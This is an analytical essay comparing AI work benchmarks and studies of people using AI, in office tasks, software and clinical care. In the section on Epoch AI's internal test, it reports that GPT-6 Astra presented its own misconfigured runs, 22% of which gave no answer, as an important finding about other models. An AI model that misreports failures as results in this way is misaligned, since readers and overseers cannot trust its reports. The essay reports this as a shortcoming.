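OSWorld, the test of desktop computer use on which GPT-5.4 narrowly outscored a group of students, consists mostly of small chores. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation, and another is to colour the background of an image green. Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark when the best models scored almost 70%, found most of the tasks realistic but simple, and typically only one part of a larger activity. Most take fewer than ten actions (clicks, text entries or key commands), and only about 12% take more than 20. One long task, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

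The students behind the 72% human score usually needed about two minutes per task, but some tasks took 15. Epoch AI suspects that much of the extra time went on learning unfamiliar software, such as the image editor GIMP. Someone who edits images for a living wouldn't need that time. A model that scores above 72% therefore does small computer chores more reliably than capable newcomers. Such a model could help anyone with an odd job in an unfamiliar program, but its score is weak evidence of how it compares with an experienced clerk.

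About 15% of the tasks require no clicking, because the model can do them by typing commands into a terminal. For another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with a short script, such as one that fills every blank cell in a table with the value above it. This is fine for a user who only wants the finished table, but a model that scores well this way might struggle with an old company portal that works only by mouse.

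Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the model is supposed to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but any reduction passes, even to an unreadable 10%. In another, the model has to find rental cars for certain dates, but it passes only if the pick-up time is noon, which isn't in the instruction. By August 2026 the leading system had reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, they could account for many of the remaining failures.

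Many other instructions are merely unclear. "Align the first textbox" could mean aligning the box or the text inside it, and an employee who wasn't sure which would ask. Epoch AI reasoned that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks, since people got 72% right. The true share could be higher, because a student who guesses the intended meaning still passes.

### Longer tasks that change halfway

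XLANG released a much harder successor to OSWorld in June 2026. According to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks.

One of the tasks is a travel claim. The agent has to read the company's guide, find the right amounts in a set of messy receipts, and match them with emails and bank records. The instructions don't include the employee's details, so the agent has to find them in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, played by another AI model with a fixed set of facts.

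The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, but it also gets a partial score based on how many it passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

The partial score includes the tasks that the model completed, so its average on the unfinished ones was lower:

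$$\frac{0.548 - 0.206}{1 - 0.206} \approx 0.43$$

The value of work that is 43% right depends on what is missing or wrong. An agent that gathers all the receipts but doesn't submit the claim saves the user some time, while one that submits the claim with the wrong amount creates extra work.

The agents usually failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate a program. They spent less than 7% of their steps recovering from mistakes. Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

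XLANG also checked some of the tasks for harmful side effects. In one case, an agent could upload a software project as requested but also expose a secret access key in one of its files. A test that checked only for the upload would count this as a success, even though the exposed key might lead to a break-in.

OSWorld 2.0 is still an imitation of paid work. Trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks after studying each field through tutorials, documentation and their own experiments with the software. Interviews with people who do the work produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. The annotators may therefore have missed difficulties that only an experienced professional would know about.

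Scores have risen quickly since June. The agent-tools company Steel.dev collects them on a leaderboard:

| System | Tasks completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | launch version |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | reported by Simular, which helped to create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | only tasks that work without the internet |
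| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |

These conditions differ too much for a precise ranking, and some of Fable 5.1's gain may come from Anthropic's changes. The partial scores of the three newer systems are within about five points of one another, but Fable 5.1 completed far more tasks than Sai. The completion rate is therefore more useful to someone who wants finished work, but OpenAI left it out of its results table for GPT-6 Astra.

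Prices have fallen too. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. Sai cost $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. A person paid $40 an hour would cost $64 for 1.6 hours. This comparison leaves out the time someone needs to check which attempts succeeded, and more than two-thirds of Sai's attempts failed.

### Why one test gives 83% and another 16%

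In spring 2026, there was evidence that AI models matched professionals at most office tasks, but also that they failed at nearly all freelance work. Both results came from tests that compared a model's work with a professional's.

GDPval was the more favourable benchmark. OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their jobs. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5.4's work to be at least as good as the expert's in 83.0% of comparisons.

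The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, with more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover.

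Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%). (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

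Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a third test, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), because strong benchmark results hadn't led to much economically important use in many professions. More than 250 industry experts helped write its tasks. According to a summary of the paper, the test has over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, all with results that can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion.

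| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | professionals in 44 occupations | paid freelance projects | industry experts in 55 fields |
| Grader | professionals in the same occupation | human evaluators | objective checks of the result |
| Success | at least as good as the expert's work | at least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | the result passes the checks |
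| Reported score | GPT-5.4: 83.0% | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have almost the same success rules, so the rules can't explain the 67-point gap. The choice of models can't explain it either, since Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.4.

The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. GDPval calls mainly for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce with text and code. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D design, video, architecture or sound, so the agent has to use professional software and judge how the result looks or sounds. The projects are also long, but length may not be the main problem, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers more time. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they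 fail at some tasks a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music by ear.

This differs from OSWorld 2.0, where completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. The two results could both hold if long tasks are difficult because they have many connected steps rather than because they take many hours. A person may spend all day on a detailed illustration without having to keep track of ten documents.

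Graders can also miss problems if they judge only how the work looks. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's results for older AI models matched the evaluators' results. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it could be useful for tracking progress but not for deciding whether to pay for a project.

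High scores on GDPval may also depend partly on its tasks being public. Mercor, the company behind the accounting study, tested models on new tasks of the same kind. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6% to 62.9%, and Claude Fable 5 fell from 78.6% to 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't obviously move Fable 5 from last to first among the five models listed. It seems more likely that some models had become especially good at the public tasks. Mercor does, however, have an interest in selling new ones.

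The Berkeley scores are harder to compare over time. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models had scored below 25% in a Berkeley study of more than 50 industries, evidently this test. In September, OpenAI listed 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It also listed 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, which was already available in July, so much of the apparent jump may come from the choice of models or a different way of scoring. The test also suits current agents better than the freelance projects do. Only 34% of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*, and agents can use code and typed commands for the rest.

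In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* pointed out that models had passed GDPval's human baseline soon after its release, while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is only a weak reason to doubt that GDPval measures whole jobs, since companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a more direct argument in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark, and expect better scores to go along with more practical value. But all three benchmarks use clearly defined tasks that come with most of what the worker needs, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model could work out what a client wants.

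### Would the maintainer accept the code?

Software is easier to test than most work because a program can run the new code and check what it does. But a project's maintainers might still reject a change that passes the tests because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or is so complicated that nobody wants to maintain it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In March 2026 it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes. METR adjusted this estimate because maintainers also reject some good changes written by people. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after a review the way a programmer normally would. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what a current agent could achieve with feedback,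 but it means the old test scores were roughly twice the share of work a project could have used unchanged.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. On the main part of version 1.1, OpenAI had listed 53.5% for the older Claude Fable 5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The two versions are different tests, so the lower score doesn't mean that the models got worse.

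OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions for FrontierCode, such as to follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated clean-up. Users can give their own agents the same instructions, so this is a reasonable way to test a product. But it makes the comparison with other companies' models less certain, unless those models were given similar instructions.

Public projects also differ from the private software that most businesses depend on. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from code the company had licensed from other firms, including work on billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. The models couldn't have seen the solutions online. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, solving the task in 38.8% of its attempts. Eight systems made 640 attempts in total, about eight per system on each task. But with only ten tasks, a different set could easily have given a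 much higher or lower figure.

### Can AI do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, plus about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

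*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had handed it in. The models did well on programming and data analysis but had more trouble when they had to use judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

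GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report like this could meet many of a rubric's requirements and still be worse than no report, because a reader might believe the finding.

The test was strict in that the models could not ask questions or get comments on a first draft, as a new employee usually can. Hong and colleagues were also judging possible replacements for their own staff, which could have made them demanding. But they were evidently willing to hand over work that a model did well enough. They dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

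*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. None of them met the standard for employees. This is good evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still not be ready to work unsupervised at a particular employer, but the tasks were too few, and came from only one research organisation, to support conclusions about office work in general.

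The best models do better in some other long tests. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules during a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A company that chose a cheaper model for doing well on short tasks could therefore be badly disappointed.

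Even a model that passed every test of computer work would not cover most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

### What partial automation is worth

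A system can be valuable long before it can do a whole job. People already delegate work to assistants who make mistakes, and they gain from it as long as checking the work takes less time than they save. Suppose a task takes a person $h$ minutes, checking the AI's version takes $c$ minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. If the person notices every failure and then does the task from scratch, the average time per task is

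$$T = c + (1 - p)h$$

The person saves time whenever $c$ is less than $ph$. For a 96-minute task, about the median in OSWorld 2.0, a 20.6% success rate saves time only if checking takes less than 20 minutes. At Fable 5.1's 41.7%, the limit is 40 minutes. The limit would be higher if the person could repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

Unnoticed failures make delegation less attractive. If the person misses one failure in ten and each missed failure takes five hours to fix, the 40-minute limit drops to about 28 minutes. A freelancer who delivers a faulty floor plan normally has to correct it and may lose the client. When an AI system draws the plan, the person who passes it on takes that risk, so they have good reason to check it carefully.

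People can also choose what to delegate. Even with an average success rate of 15.8%, an agent could be useful to a studio that sent it only the kinds of project it usually gets right. *JobBench* (2026) tests models on 130 tasks that professionals in 35 occupations would like to hand over. The best of 36 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the benchmark's detailed rubrics. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

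Progress has been fast on most of these tests. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, partly because of better software around the models. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few kinds of work. A company that rejected a system a year ago because it failed half the time should probably test a new one.

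Hong and colleagues expect much of the economic effect to come when models are good enough for people to hand over a task completely. The formula partly supports this. With 30 minutes of checking, a 41.7% success rate saves only 10 minutes on the 96-minute task, and a 90% rate saves 56. At 99%, the person might check only one result in ten, which would cut the average checking time to 3 minutes and raise the saving to about 92 minutes, not counting losses from any failures the person misses.

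## What happens when people use the system

Most benchmarks leave out the user. The tester gives the system a complete question and scores its answer, but a patient or an office worker has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide whether to act on it. A system can therefore beat people on a test without helping its users.

It helps to keep four quantities apart:

- $H$, the score of people without the AI system but with their usual resources
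- $A$, the score of the AI system on its own
- $T$, the score of people who use the system
- $\max(H, A)$, the higher of $H$ and $A$

A superhuman score means that the system alone scores higher than people alone, or $A > H$. Uplift is the difference in results between people who get the system and people who don't, or $T - H$. Sometimes people and the system together also beat whichever of them is better alone, so that $T > \max(H, A)$, which is a much stronger result than uplift.

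Suppose physicians diagnose 60% of a set of cases correctly, a model diagnoses 90%, and physicians with the model diagnose 75%. The uplift is 15 points, so the model is useful to these physicians, but it diagnoses more cases correctly without them. If they had copied all its answers, they would have scored 90%. In practice, people often don't know that a system is better than they are, and the system can only use the information they give it.

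### Patients who asked a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. In the study, 1,298 UK adults each played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very bad headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

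The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of their answers. Using the models therefore did not measurably help people choose what to do, and it made them worse at working out what might be wrong.

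The researchers also searched the conversations to see whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point:

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Anywhere in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

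The drop from the first row to the second mostly comes from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

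The drop from the second row to the third comes from users' choices. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. But that alone could raise the first row by only about five points. To help these users much more, a model would have to ask for the missing symptoms and make clear which possibility is urgent. Newer models may well do this better. Bean and colleagues expected them to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2026.

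Benchmark scores at the time wouldn't have predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 medical exam questions from MedQA that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### Physicians and programmers

Professionals should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the reply. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians a set of written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and the others had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the references.

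Inexperience may explain part of this. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a summary of an article in a *BMJ* journal, notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced AI system. But the researchers who tested GPT-4 alone could write its instructions carefully.

The same group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a better result. It tested 92 physicians on five cases about treatment rather than diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, but they took about two minutes longer per case. Graders gave points for each item on a list, so some of the gain may have come from physicians writing down more options.

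*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person tended to lower the system's score when the system was better. Combinations did relatively well when people had to create something, such as a text or a picture, and badly when they had to choose between fixed answers.

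A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the system's advice is wrong, while a weaker person has to guess and will sometimes reject good advice. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a current chatbot. They are good evidence that people often do a poor job of combining their own judgment with a system's advice, but they don't show how large the loss is with today's models.

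METR measured how long software tasks took rather than how well people did them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes 16 programmers who completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

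METR tried again with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although neither result was statistically significant. METR suspected that the true benefit was larger, because some programmers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others had held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is a more lasting reason for caution, because companies often judge AI tools by asking employees whether they save time.

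### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which commented on a patient's record when the clinician clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

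Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red warning is one the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. This design avoids two of the problems in the Oxford experiment, because nobody has to work out what to tell the model and its most urgent advice is hard to overlook.

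*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. The reduction in errors grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Over the study, the share of visits in which the first warning was red fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians may have been learning from it.

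These are large improvements, but several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and the reviewers saw only the written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

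*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test in Penda's clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. These rates are not directly comparable because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. The busiest clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, this is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the effect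 could plausibly range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Very few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement and made any improvement hard to detect. The researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to pick up modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

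A small benefit could still be worth having. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if it does prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, it costs about $8 per failure prevented, excluding software development and maintenance. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient. Some benefits are too rare to show up in an average. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits the tool with helping to find a child's illness, which a specialist then confirmed and which may require surgery. The clinician said the child "would have just gone home" without it.

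Reviewers also judged records in the AI group to be better. The odds of their rating the diagnosis appropriate were 1.7 times as high as in the group without AI, and the ratio was about the same for the treatment plan. But clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% completely, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the experts thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases. The tool might have helped more patients if clinicians had followed more of its good advice.

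### Would patients do better without the doctor?

That possibility is at the centre of a dispute that began in August 2026, when the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the leading medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They also argued that once AI is consistently better alone, a physician who supervises it will probably make care worse. They concluded that this prospect is "unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates.

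Two of the four have a financial interest in the answer. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. Vinod Khosla could also benefit if doctors stay involved. Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* discloses that he has invested in a start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants, although such a company could save a lot of money if it no longer needed the doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA), which opposes the argument, isn't neutral either, because it represents physicians whose jobs are at stake.

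The argument about supervision is easiest to check with some arithmetic. Let $p$ be the system's accuracy, $s$ the share of its correct answers that the physician spoils by overruling them, and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the physician corrects. Together they are right this often:

$$T = p(1 - s) + (1 - p)r$$

Suppose the physician changes 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones and fixes 40% of the wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, supervision raises accuracy to 84%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same supervision lowers accuracy to about 92%, because there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors can introduce errors when they correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. At that level, supervision would raise accuracy only if the physician were more than 999 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to change a correct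 one to a wrong one.

So the argument is valid if physicians keep overruling the system at the same rate even as it improves, but they might not. If the physician in the example learned to trust the 95% system and changed only 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy would rise to 96%. A clinic could also send physicians only the cases in which the system has low confidence, as some breast screening trials used AI to decide how many radiologists should read a scan.

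Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so accuracy figures alone can't show whether the physician's changes help patients overall. When the system is 95% accurate, the physician who spoils 5% of its correct answers introduces about 2.4 errors for each one fixed. Patients would still be better off if the fixed errors were on average more than 2.4 times as harmful as the introduced ones, for example because the physician mostly caught missed emergencies and mostly added unnecessary tests.

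Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence in the *JAMA* article. On the effect of supervision, Emanuel and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI didn't outperform AI alone. They offer two explanations. People tend to distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, and physicians may lose skills as they rely on AI more. The ignored warnings in Kenya fit the first explanation.

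But physicians also trust AI too much. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got accurate suggestions. This weakens the case for relying on physicians to catch the AI's errors, since even trained physicians let some through. It doesn't support removing physicians, because every planted error would then have reached the patient.

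*American Medical Association Fires Back* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that some of the studies were simulations. Much of the evidence does come from simulations. In one study, Google's AMIE system and physicians interviewed actors who played patients. Other physicians rated AMIE's questions about the main complaint favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the human interviewers. In another, Microsoft's MAI-DxO competed with physicians who could not consult colleagues or textbooks. In the interview with Southwick, Emanuel agreed that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blamed on the lack of rules for approval, liability and payment.

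Some of the evidence involves real patients. Brodeur and colleagues used real emergency department records, although no patient's treatment depended on the result. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. These patients benefited from having software do a physician's task, but much of the benefit probably came from frequent contact, since a physician can't call each patient every day. The trial therefore isn't strong evidence that the AI had better judgment.

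Whyte also pointed to the Oxford experiment, in which people got little help from chatbots. The physician Robert Wachter cited it too, in an essay arguing that physicians are needed to draw the relevant facts out of patients. In a reply included in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler argued that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms and weren't patients themselves. In their view, someone with the worst headache of their life would say so, while a participant who had only read about it might write "bad headache".

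Acting could explain part of the gap between the models alone and their users. But the control group was acting too, and it named conditions better with a search engine than the models' users did. Real patients also leave out symptoms they don't realize are important. And Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main counterexample, AMIE, was itself tested on actors. A stronger objection to the Oxford study is that its participants had to lead the conversation and make the final decision, while AMIE conducts the interview itself. The Oxford results may not apply to a system that does both jobs well.

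Emanuel and Baker-Butler's other counterexample is a study of 461 real visits to an online clinic. An AI system questioned each patient in a chat and suggested a treatment before a physician saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's suggestions higher than the physicians' decisions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that physicians made care worse even with access to the AI's advice. But Zeltzer and colleagues, who ran the study, didn't know whether the physicians had looked at the advice, and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study is reasonable evidence that the system gave good advice on common complaints, but it can't show what happens when a physician supervises the system.

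*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes the more basic objection that most of these studies measure whether someone took the right steps, such as making the correct diagnosis. Hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on such measures don't always mean healthier patients. Ranji cites the trial in Kenya, where records improved but treatment failures did not decrease.

The trial can't show that better records made no difference to patients, because it left open a modest reduction in failures. It also tested clinicians who had AI, not AI alone, and those clinicians ignored a lot of good advice, so Emanuel could cite it as a case of people wasting a useful system. But Ranji is still right that nobody has shown the better outcomes from AI alone across primary care that the *JAMA* article predicts.

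Whyte's remaining argument is that medicine involves more than diagnosis. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would agree, but they might change their minds if the model made fewer fatal mistakes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but think that a person still has to weigh the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome. A clinic could meet this demand without letting physicians overrule every diagnosis. For example, the system could diagnose the patient, and the physician could discuss with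 the patient whether the treatment is worth its side effects.

A trial could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning patients to physicians alone, physicians with AI, or AI alone with a physician on call for emergencies. Conditions like diabetes or high blood pressure would be the easiest to start with, because researchers can measure the outcome within weeks and don't need 100,000 patients. The result for one condition wouldn't automatically apply to others.

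### Testing people and AI together

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) call for developers to routinely measure how well people do with an AI system. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so if every leaderboard compares AI alone with people alone, developers will work on systems that replace people and neglect skills such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping users learn. The Oxford conversations, in which models often weren't told about a crucial symptom, illustrate why asking questions matters.

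A system with a higher score can be less useful to its users. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate system led to worse results for the people who worked with it, because they found it harder to predict when it would be wrong. Someone who knows that a system always has trouble with handwritten forms can check those. If a new version makes half as many mistakes but they are spread across all kinds of documents, the user may catch fewer of them.

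Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. Test the system alone, which is fast and cheap, to check its basic abilities.
2. Test it with simulated users, such as other AI models that play the part of a person, to improve how it works with people.
3. Test it with real people before releasing it for important uses.

One objection to testing with people is that it is slow and expensive. Developers can run a benchmark overnight, but recruiting 1,298 people takes weeks, and the model may be out of date by the time researchers publish the results. The Oxford team collected its data in autumn 2024 and published in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers could share testing platforms, recruit participants online and save the third tier for systems close to release. This reply is more plausible given that the Oxford team paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in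 total, which is a trivial sum for a company that trains large models.

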